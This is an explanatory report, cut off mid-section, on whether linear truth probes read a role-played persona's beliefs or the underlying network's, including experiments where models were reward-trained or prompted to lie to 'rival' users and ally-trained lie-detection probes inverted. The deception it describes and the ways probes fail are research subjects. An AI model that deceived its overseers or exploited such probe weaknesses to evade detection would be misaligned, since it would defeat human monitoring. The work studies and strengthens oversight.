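# Whether probes read the beliefs of a simulated persona or of the underlying network

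## What is a truth probe, and whose beliefs might it be reading?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to score how far the model treats a statement as true. Researchers build these probes because a model's words do not reliably show what it has learned. Models sometimes write falsehoods that they would correct in another context. They also play characters, some of whom lie or are wrong, and then it is unclear whose view the score reflects.

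*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) begins with a model that states in its ordinary voice that the Earth orbits the Sun but asserts the opposite when it plays Aristotle. A probe could score the sentence "The Sun orbits the Earth" while the model is in character.

The obvious interpretation of a low score is that the network (the trained weights and the computation they carry out, whichever persona is speaking) still represents the claim as false, and that playing Aristotle changes only the words it produces. But a probe that had only learned to detect claims that modern writers reject would give the same low score. A high score is harder to interpret. Playing Aristotle may change what the network represents as true for as long as the prompt lasts. Or the network may represent Aristotle's opinions alongside its own answer, and the probe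 may be detecting Aristotle's. The probe may also be responding to whichever answer the prompt calls for, in which case the score carries no information about anyone's beliefs. Choosing between these interpretations requires some knowledge of how a probe works and what its makers trained it on.

### From text to vectors

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers, partly using information from earlier tokens. Researchers call this changing vector the residual stream, and the numbers in it activations.

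*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly probes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A twelve-token sentence therefore produces 384 vectors, one for each token at each layer, and a probe typically reads just one of them. It is usually one from the last token, because information flows only forwards through the text and no earlier position can reflect the whole statement.

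A chat model reads a conversation as one token sequence, with special markers separating the turns. The system prompt comes first and gives general instructions. The user turn holds the person's message, and the assistant turn holds the reply. In an example from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the user asks whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. The model replies that the landing was real when the system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant", but that the government faked it when the prompt is "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist".

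The weights are identical in the two runs because prompting changes only the input text and, as a result, the activations. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, which changes the weights. Sturgeon and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned models on 300 question-and-answer pairs for each persona, all in that persona's voice. A prompted Aristotle disappears when the prompt is removed, whereas fine-tuning a model to speak as Aristotle changes the network itself, though how deeply is an empirical question.

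### Two ways to fit a probe

To fit a probe, an experimenter starts with statements already labeled true or false. The experimenter runs each one through the model, saves the vector h at the chosen token and layer, and looks for a direction in vector space that separates the true statements from the false ones.

The simplest method averages. Let μ⁺ be the mean vector of the true statements and μ⁻ the mean vector of the false ones. The direction is the difference between them, and the score of a new statement depends on how far its vector points that way:

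θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p = σ(θ·h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The dot product θ·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the sigmoid σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, with μ⁺ = (3, 1) and μ⁻ = (1, 1), so that θ = (2, 0). Experimenters first subtract the overall mean, here (2, 1), so that zero falls midway between the classes. For a new statement with the vector (2.5, −1), this leaves (0.5, −2). The dot product is then 1 and the score is about 0.73, which counts as true because it is above 0.5. The second entry doesn't affect the score because μ⁺ and μ⁻ have the same second entry.

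Logistic regression has nearly the same form:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here an optimiser searches for the weights w and offset b that best fit the labelled examples, with confident mistakes penalised most heavily. Poulis and colleagues omit b, which is possible when the vectors are already centred. Either θ or w can serve as the "truth direction".

Logistic regression and the difference of means can classify equally well and still point in different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose the network represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, not quite at right angles to the first. Logistic regression tilts its boundary to cancel interference from the unrelated feature, which helps it classify the training examples but moves it away from the truth direction. A feature that varies independently of truth averages out in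 the difference of means.

In both methods the labels do the steering. A deception probe uses the same machinery with different labels, honest against deceptive behaviour or instructions instead of true against false statements. (There are also unsupervised methods, which look for a direction without true/false labels.)

### Scoring the probe

The standard measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a truth probe, this is the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Random scoring would average 0.5. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than both false scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 are higher than only the 0.2. The true statement therefore scores higher in four of the six possible true–false pairs, which gives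 an AUROC of about 0.67.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a role-play prompt lowered all five scores by 0.1, every statement would look slightly more false, but the AUROC would stay at 0.67. Sturgeon and colleagues want to know whether a persona moves particular claims towards "true", so they also report shifts on a scale where 0 is a model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average score for true ones.

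A probe with an AUROC of 0.5 ranks true and false statements no better than chance. A probe with an AUROC of 0 ranks every false statement above every true one, which is very unlikely unless the activations separate the two cleanly. This report calls any score below 0.5 an inversion. When a probe inverts under role-play, the activations still carry information about truth, but something has reversed the ranking. The character's beliefs are one possible cause.

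### What the experimenter chooses

The layer a truth probe reads affects its results more than early work assumed. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements, but their AUROC on negated ones fell to about 0, which means they ranked false statements above true ones. These probes had mostly picked up a signal that depends on whether the sentence contains a "not", so someone who looked only at layer 7 would wrongly conclude that the model itself reverses true and false. Probes at middle layers handled both kinds of statement well.

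The direction a probe finds also depends on the surrounding text. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, a much smaller change than asking the model to be Aristotle, and trained new probes. In the early and middle layers, the new directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the old ones.

Studies also differ in whose words the probe reads. Text is on-policy if the model under study generated it, and prefilled if the experimenter wrote it into the model's turn as though the model had said it. Sturgeon and colleagues instead place the statement in the user turn and read the vector at its final token. Von Klinski and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the model would make the statement itself. The objection is fair, but Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results barely changed when they rescored the statements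 in the assistant turn.

On-policy text also has a drawback. If all the true statements come from the helpful assistant and all the false ones come from the conspiracy theorist, a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting which system prompt the model was given. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore run a second test in which they prefill both answers under the conspiracy theorist's prompt. This removes the shortcut, but the model would be unlikely to produce the true answer under that prompt.

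Lastly, a probe may be frozen or refitted. Experimenters train a frozen probe in one condition, usually the model's ordinary behaviour, and apply it unchanged in every other. This tests whether statements still fall on the same side of the old boundary. They train a refitted probe afresh in each condition, which tests whether any direction there separates true from false. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so a frozen probe may do badly on a fine-tuned model that still distinguishes truth from falsehood. A refitted probe avoids this problem, but its success does not show that the model still uses the same representation. Sturgeon and colleagues keep the original probe when they only prompt the model and retrain the probe when they change the weights.

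### The search for a truth direction

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes began with Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of image networks, and Azaria and Mitchell later applied the technique to truthfulness in language models.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected a truth signal because registering whether a statement is false helps a model predict what comes next. A text that has just stated that the Sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while one that has stated the reverse is more likely to move on to the other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later showed this happening in a one-layer model trained on data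 where true statements appear alongside true ones and false alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and then, after much more training, came to separate true from false along a line, which lowered its prediction error. On this account, the signal exists because it helps the model predict what sort of text is coming, which is close to assessing the speaker.

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not look for a single direction. They always tested it on a topic left out of its training. Its average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7B and 83% on Llama-2-7B, two open models from Meta. Asking OPT directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, did little better than guessing. The classifier did worse on 245 sentences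 that OPT had generated itself, the case that matters most for catching a lie. Its accuracy there was between 56% and 64%, and reached 71% only after they adjusted the cut-off between "true" and "false".

Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that these classifiers failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that the classifiers had learned some correlate of truth rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark addressed the problem with cleaner data. They used fixed templates to write simple, uncontroversial statements about things like which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger, and added negated and combined versions. They also included non-factual texts that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, because a probe might only be measuring how probable a sentence is.

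In the two larger Llama-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked how much of that transfer the wording alone could explain. A classifier that used only the words scored 49%, against 97% for the published difference-of-means probes. Probability does not explain the results either, because true sentences among the negated translations tend to be the improbable ones, and probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on such data. But the probes did not always transfer well. When trained only on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", the probe for the 13-billion model was right 7% of the time, nearly inverting true and false, and the probe for the 70-billion model was right 55% of the time.

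Marks and Tegmark then asked whether the model makes any use of the direction. They showed it two Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to mark. While the model processed a false translation, they added the probe's direction to its activations, scaled so that the shift would carry the average false statement to the average true one. They measured the result as

effect = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

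where PD is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE: PD⁺ for true statements, PD⁻ for false ones, and PD* for false ones after the shift. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 that the model marked false statements TRUE as confidently as real truths. In the 13-billion model, the difference-of-means direction from plain and negated city statements scored 0.85. Logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33, although the two probes classified about equally well.

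This is good evidence that the model's TRUE and FALSE answers depend on something along that direction. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth, because the direction derived from merely likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 in the same test. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true translations in that dataset are nearly always the probable ones. They also say that statements this uncontroversial cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

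Two years later, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that some models lack a consistent truth direction. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics on Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five on Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six on the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues attribute the earlier failures on negated statements to the weaker models rather than to the probes. When they trained the same probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so simple probes do not produce a truth direction when the model has none.

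The 0.5 threshold is low, and the results may also depend on the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues read each model at a single layer, the 12th in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that layer 12 is a transition point in the chat version of that model, where the signal that flips when "not" is added is still as strong as the general one. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from the layer rather than the model. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one from 2023: capable models separate simple truths from simple falsehoods along a line, at suitable depths, and for statements that require recall more than calculation.

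### The assistant is a character too

All of these experiments used statements on which nearly everyone agrees, and most presented them without a speaker, whereas a chat model always has one. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a large body of text by many kinds of author. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), this enables the network to play different characters by predicting what each might say. Developers then use example conversations, human feedback and written principles to teach it to play one character in particular, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. When a user sends a message, the network writes the next turn of the dialogue as that character would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares this assistant to a character in a story that the model generates. Lu and colleagues had three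 models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. They found the default assistant at one end of the main axis of variation, near roles such as consultant and reviewer and far from roles such as ghost and bard.

Removing the Aristotle persona therefore leaves the default assistant, the persona that appears when nobody asks for another, rather than the bare network. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as the answer that the default assistant gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts that answer, whatever character is speaking. This standard is practical, but it doesn't address whether the network has beliefs apart from its characters. On the simulator view, it would have none, because the model only produces characters and is none of them.

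When a model plays its default assistant character and has no reason to lie, what the network has learned, what the character believes and the answer the prompt calls for usually coincide. Researchers have separated them in several ways. The simplest is to tell the model to lie. Others are to ask it to play someone with false beliefs, or to let a role build up over a long conversation. Fine-tuning can also train a character into the weights, and a backdoor can hide one until the prompt contains a particular cue.

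## What do different accounts of a language model predict that a probe will find?

The simulator view places beliefs in the characters and not in the network. Other accounts place them elsewhere, and they imply different truth probe results when a character is mistaken. Few of their proponents were writing about truth probes, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their positions.

### A simulator without opinions

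Proponents of the simulator view compare a trained network to the laws of physics, and a character it produces to a student taking an exam. The laws govern everything that happens in the exam room, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student, not to physics. Similarly, they attribute a character's opinions to the character rather than the network, because the same network would produce a character with the opposite opinions if given a different prompt.

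Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, hold that the simulator has no beliefs or goals, not even simulated ones, although its characters can appear to have them. In their account, the network keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than committing to one, and each new token narrows the range. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a player gives up and asks a chatbot to reveal its secret object, then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it had not picked an object beforehand.

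A character's beliefs may be just as unsettled when the prompt describes the character only briefly. "You are an ancient Greek astronomer" leaves open whether the speaker agrees with Aristotle or with Aristarchus, who put the Sun at the centre. A probe that reads the character's belief should then give a middling score to the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun.

Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network explicitly represents its characters, so their account does not predict a probe result. It does rule out treating any probe score as evidence of what the simulator believes. But they accept that the weights contain information, which can be wrong. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as the champions, they describe this as a character speaking in good faith from bad information in the weights. They distinguish it from making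 things up, where the answer varies each time the model regenerates it, and from playing a deceiver, where the answer changes with the context.

The simulated Aristotle doesn't fit any of these descriptions. He is sincere, but the model's weights contain the right information. By the behavioural test he would resemble a deceiver, because the model answers differently once it stops playing him. A truth probe might help, since it doesn't rely on the model's answers, but the simulator view allows either a low or a high score for "The Sun orbits the Earth".

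The paper is also explicitly about base models, which have learned only to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues warn that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

### A model of many authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) makes the more testable claim that a model predicting text sometimes infers part of what the text's author believes, wants and intends, and that these inferences shape the text it generates.

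Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one unnamed author. Some authors believed one set of statements, A, some believed a different set, B, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on the articles without author labels. A linear classifier using the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. When he started the network from its average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

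The network as a whole has no consistent view of this small world, because the articles it was trained on contradict one another. Andreas concludes more generally in a footnote that if a model's training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. In his view, beliefs exist only for the agents that the model represents in context. Of the accounts here, this comes closest to a prediction about truth probes, although he does not present it as one. Taken literally, it implies that a probe applied to Aristotle's speech could find Aristotle's belief but no separate belief of the network's own.

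However, the design of the encyclopedia favours that conclusion. It has equal numbers of A-type and B-type authors, and its articles don't describe a real world, so neither set of statements is true. Real authors who disagree about the Sun agree about many other things, and a single store of common facts helps to predict them all. Predicting some text also takes more than knowing its author's opinions. For example, a network that can factorise can better predict a list of large numbers followed by their prime factors. Both considerations favour a shared model of the world alongside the models of individual authors, and Andreas's experiment doesn't rule out a shared model.

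### The assistant as a selected persona

The Persona Selection Model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, extends these ideas to chat models. Pre-training on general text gives the network a distribution over personas. Post-training, the fine-tuning that produces a chat model, then works like evidence about one of these personas, the assistant. Each example raises the weight of versions of the assistant that would have given its reply and lowers the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution, and the prompt narrows it further. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network, but reasonable to attribute them to the assistant.

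If the model is playing Aristotle and "The Sun orbits the Earth" still scores low, the score may reflect the assistant's belief persisting under the role. An experiment by Marks and colleagues makes this more plausible. They wrote a user message asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a dice problem if a coin landed heads and to plan the poisoning of a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences seem to have affected text written in the user's voice, and its beliefs might also affect text written in another voice.

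Marks and colleagues also discuss a fictional character who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may share the mistake, or may be using the number for an unrelated purpose, such as a coded message. Marks and colleagues use the example to explain odd errors by AI assistants, but it also applies to probes. A probe can find the correct answer only if the network, as author, represents it somewhere. It presumably does in Aristotle's case, but it needs only Aristotle's astronomy to write his lines, so the modern answer may not be active while he speaks.

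The Persona Selection Model leaves open whether anything besides the persona has aims. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views:

- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask.
- On the "operating system" view, the network runs a simulation and has no aims at all.
- The "router" view lies between these. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas, for example to keep users engaged, and so pursues a goal that none of the personas has.
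- There might also be another human-like persona, an actor, behind the assistant, or a storyline that takes the assistant somewhere it never planned to go.

Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right, though they note that chat models usually show no coherent goals outside conversations, which they count as evidence against strong shoggoth views. All three views concern aims, but they also have consequences for beliefs. A shoggoth would need its own view of the world to act on, and that view should stay the same whichever persona it presents. An actor's beliefs would also stay the same across roles, but the actor is itself a persona. On the operating system view, stored facts could stay the same under every role without being anyone's beliefs. A truth score that doesn't change when the model plays Aristotle is therefore compatible with all three.

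Marks and colleagues make one prediction about reading activations. They expect the network to represent the assistant deceiving someone much as it represents deceptive people in its training text, which would keep deception probes useful. The prediction concerns a trait of the persona, not whether a given sentence is true.

### Playing a role and realising one

According to Sturgeon and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished in 2025 between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it. The answer can therefore vary from case to case, since a model might play Aristotle after a one-line prompt and realise him after extensive training.

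Sturgeon and colleagues test this distinction by comparing falsehoods that a historical figure would have accepted with falsehoods on the same topics that he would have rejected. If the model has realised the role, the probe's scores should move towards "true" for the accepted falsehoods but not for the rejected ones. If the model is only playing the role, neither set of scores should move much. If both move together, the more likely explanation is that the role has shifted the probe's scores overall.

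### Why would a truth direction exist?

A truth signal can help a network predict what comes next, as Azaria and Mitchell expected. Two accounts of how it helps both start with who is speaking.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that networks group together writers whose texts have features in common. Encyclopedias and scientific articles share a formal style and a habit of citing sources, and both are usually right. A network that has grouped them can expect truth from an unfamiliar text of the same sort. (Joshi and colleagues use "persona" for the group, not for a single character.)

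Joshi and colleagues trained a linear probe on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probe predicted from the question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful. At the best layer it reached an F1 score of about 65%, well above guessing. (F1 combines how many cases a classifier misses with how many false alarms it raises.) Probing the finished answer improved the score only slightly, so much of what a probe finds in an answer may be present before the model answers. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model identifies what sort of speaker it is dealing with, though the probe may have learned to recognise trick questions instead.

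They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers, which raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated TruthfulQA questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the share only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning clearly lowered it, to 31%. So the evidence that the effect of fine-tuning generalizes to new material is stronger for untruthful answers than for truthful ones.

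Joshi and colleagues' most revealing experiment uses invented arithmetic. Each equation begins with a speaker's name, and each operator has a true and a false meaning. One speaker might read a symbol as addition and get 5 from 3 and 2, while another reads it as subtraction and gets 1. In one dataset, speakers A and B are truthful about nearly everything and C and D about almost nothing. In the other, each speaker is truthful about a different quarter of the operators. Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on each dataset. They then trained probes to predict, before the answer appeared, whether it would be truthful, and tested them on operators the probes had not seen. The probes did better when the data contained a consistently truthful group. Without one, results varied widely between runs.

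In the dataset with a truthful group, however, the speaker's name is enough to predict whether the answer will be truthful. Two speakers also use each meaning, so Joshi and colleagues could have swapped the labels "true" and "false" without changing the structure of the data. A probe that succeeds on this dataset may only be distinguishing two groups of speakers.

In a follow-up experiment, however, Joshi and colleagues trained new probes to recover the answers themselves, using an operator for which the model had been given no examples from the speaker. For a speaker who had been untruthful about the other three operators, the probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96% of the time. Control probes for an unrelated operation scored 48% and 25%. The probes could also recover both answers for a speaker who had always been truthful. Joshi and colleagues suggest that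 the network computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the speaker. If large models do the same, a model simulating Aristotle has both his astronomy and modern astronomy in its activations, and a probe reads whichever one its training labels matched.

Ravfogel and colleagues explain the direction without names or differences of style. Each of their training sequences contains two facts, such as the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. A hidden variable, set once per sequence, makes both facts correct with probability ρ and otherwise replaces both answers with random ones. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores this variable can do no better than to give the second correct answer the probability

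P = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

where N is the number of possible answers. If it checks the first fact against memory, it can be almost certain of the second after a match and spread its bets after a mismatch. When N is large, the average saving in prediction error is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This saving is one bit when half the sequences are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The smaller saving was still enough for the truth signal to appear. With ρ at 0.99, it appeared after about 7,500 batches of training, while memorising the facts took fewer than 1,000.

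Ravfogel and colleagues traced how this works in the simplest version of the model. When the answer matches the stored fact, the vectors for the subject and the answer partly cancel, so their sum is shorter. The network then rescales every vector to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect. The rescaling also makes the next prediction more confident after a true statement.

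The comparison is with the network's own memory, which gives some support to the view that probes read what the network has learned. But the hidden variable is the reliability of the whole sequence, much like the reliability of a speaker. In this data a correct first fact nearly always means a reliable sequence, so a probe trained on true and false labels could learn to detect either the fact's correctness or the sequence's reliability. "True" here also means only that the answer usually follows the subject in training, so a sufficiently popular myth would count as true.

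Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in Llama-3-8B. The model gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Pushing the activations along the truth direction tended to raise that probability, even with the false sentences still in the prompt. So the direction influences whether the model continues truthfully, as it would if it signaled how reliable the text is.

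Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events labelled "certainly false" appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. Those labels record whether an event happened according to the article, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place also counts as false.

Neither account quite covers someone like Aristotle, who is right about most everyday matters and wrong in a consistent way about a few others. The unreliable speakers in Joshi and colleagues' main dataset are wrong about almost everything, and the false answers in Ravfogel and colleagues' data are random. A direction that tracks a speaker's reliability should score his true and false sentences alike, while one that tracks his beliefs should score his errors as true.

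### What each reading predicts for Aristotle

Suppose a prompt asks for Aristotle's sincere views, and the probe scores two sentences in his voice. The table gives the result each reading predicts if the probe reads only that one thing. All of these predictions are inferences.

Several rows are identical, so this pair of sentences cannot distinguish them. The network's model of the world would differ from the assistant's belief if developers had trained the assistant to give an answer that conflicts with what the network has otherwise learned. Aristotle's belief would differ from the prescribed answer, the one the prompt calls for, if the prompt told him to lie. Likelihood is harder to isolate, because a sentence that suits a character is usually also one he is likely to say. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. Clumsy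 wording could help separate likelihood from belief, since it makes a sentence less likely without changing whether Aristotle would agree with it.

| What the probe reads | "The Earth orbits the Sun" (true) | "The Sun orbits the Earth" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| The network's model of the world | High | Low |
| The default assistant's belief | High | Low |
| The active persona's belief | Low | High |
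| The prescribed answer | Low | High |
| The likelihood of the text, given the role | Low | High |
| The speaker's general reliability | Same score as the false sentence | Same score as the true sentence |

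## Why can a probe trained on honest answers not show whose belief it reads?

Most truth probes learn from the default assistant's honest answers. In those answers, the truth, the assistant's belief and the answer it is supposed to give are the same, so training cannot select for one over the others. They differ only when the model has to say something false, which happens after the probe has been trained.

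### A toy version

The following is an illustration, not a description of a real network. Suppose a model is answering yes-or-no questions and its activations carry two signals. The signal t is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The signal a is +1 if the prompt calls for a yes and −1 if it calls for a no. A linear probe gives the score

s = αt + βa

where α and β are the weights it puts on the two signals. When the model answers honestly, a = t, and the score becomes

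s = (α + β)t

Any probe with α + β above 0 then scores perfectly on honest data. A probe with α = 1 and β = 0 reads only the truth, and one with α = 0 and β = 1 reads only the prescribed answer, but both get the same score. Testing on held-out honest examples or collecting more of them can't distinguish the two probes.

When the model must lie, a = −t, and the score becomes

s = (α − β)t

The AUROC is still 1 if α is larger than β, but 0 if β is larger. Changing α and β from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 therefore turns a perfect probe into a perfectly reversed one, even though the activations contain t in both cases.

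The weights α and β depend on how strongly the network represents each signal. Suppose it represents t with strength c along one direction and the prescribed answer a with strength d along a perpendicular direction. On honest data, the difference of means then points along (c, d), so α is proportional to c² and β to d². The probe therefore inverts wherever the prescribed answer is the stronger signal. This probably happens mainly in late layers, where the network is preparing its next token.

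This is an example of aliasing, where two candidate labels agree on all of a probe's training examples, so we cannot tell from the data which one the probe learned. Aliasing also explains why Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes reversed on negated statements. The probes were trained on plain statements, where truth and the signal that flips with "not" agree.

### Allies and rivals

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that produces aliasing in real models. The system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, such as the setting of an access flag. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a single letter in a code that changes every trial, so the letter does not reveal the value. Jayabahu recorded four labels per trial. The table shows them for a trial where the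 flag is 1, L means 0 and K means 1.

| Label | What it records | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Model's answer | The value the model actually reports | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

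The probes are logistic regressions on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its answer letter. On ally trials, the prescribed answer is always the true one, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe are trained on the same labels. The two probes are therefore identical and give the same scores.

On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which fixes how the probe's two AUROCs relate. Take any pair of rival trials in which one secret value is 1 and the other 0. As a truth probe, the probe gets the pair right if the trial with value 1 has the higher score. As a prescribed-answer probe, it gets the pair right if the trial with value 0 does. Every pair counts towards exactly one of the two AUROCs, and a tie adds half to each, so

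AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

This follows from the labels alone, so it would hold for any model. Jayabahu measured it at 751 combinations of run and layer only to check the code.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to play the game. The model earned +1 for telling an ally the truth and −1 for lying to one. With a rival, it earned +1.5 for lying and −2 for telling the truth. After training, it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. By the equation above, it was a nearly perfect probe for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the secret value as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs.

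A linear probe could recover the secret value, so it was still in the activations. The mixed probe can't have succeeded by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because the truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of those two features can express that rule. The mixed probe also wasn't the ally probe with its sign reversed. That would put the two directions 180 degrees apart, but they were about 55 degrees apart at the final layer in four reward-trained models.

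The comparison is not entirely fair because the mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally probe had about 350. Jayabahu did not test the probes with equal numbers of examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The mixed probe also needs labelled examples of the model lying, which will not be available for a model that nobody has yet caught in a lie.

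### Which answer does an inverted probe follow?

The pattern recurred in some other models but not all. The table gives the ally-trained probe's final-layer AUROC for truth on rival trials. The mixed probe scored 1.000 in every row.

| Model | Lies to rivals | Ally-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 |
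| Qwen2.5-14B, told to lie by the prompt | 93.7% | 0.019 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to lie by the prompt | 79.7% | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 |

The last two models gave rivals a false answer about half the time because they had learned to give them one fixed value whatever the secret was. The task still prescribed the opposite of the truth, but their probes did not invert. The toy model would give this result if *a* stood for the answer a model is about to give instead of the one the task prescribes. On rival trials, *a* would then be constant, and only *t* could affect the ranking. This is an inference that Jayabahu's data do not settle. The two answers are identical in models that never make a mistake, and Jayabahu did not report how the probe scored against each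 answer on trials where a model made a mistake.

In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained probe's AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals at least 90% of the time, then fell to near 0. The change is similarly abrupt in the toy model, where the AUROC stays constant as β grows, then flips when β passes α. A probe at a middle layer classified the secret value with at least 86% accuracy throughout.

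The rate of lying does not reliably predict whether a probe inverts. A Mistral model prompted to deceive lied to rivals on every trial, but its probe did not invert and scored 0.970. The model was also wrong with allies 47% of the time, so it was hardly following the rule. Every probe inverted in the models that were truthful to allies at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time.

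Jayabahu compared eight pairs of models from other families that followed the rule perfectly whether they were trained or instructed to deceive, and the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 in all of them. Results on Llama-3.1-8B had seemed to show that training a model to deceive hides the truth in a way that instructing it does not. There, the probe scored 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 when a prompt asked for the lies, but the instructed model lied less reliably.

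### Two good probes that disagree

Retraining a probe can produce an inversion even when the model's weights stay the same. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and gave them all to the same Llama-3.1-8B. The mildest was a hint that the model might consider whether to reveal the value, and the strongest was an order to always lie. In this version of the game, the model answers with the digit itself.

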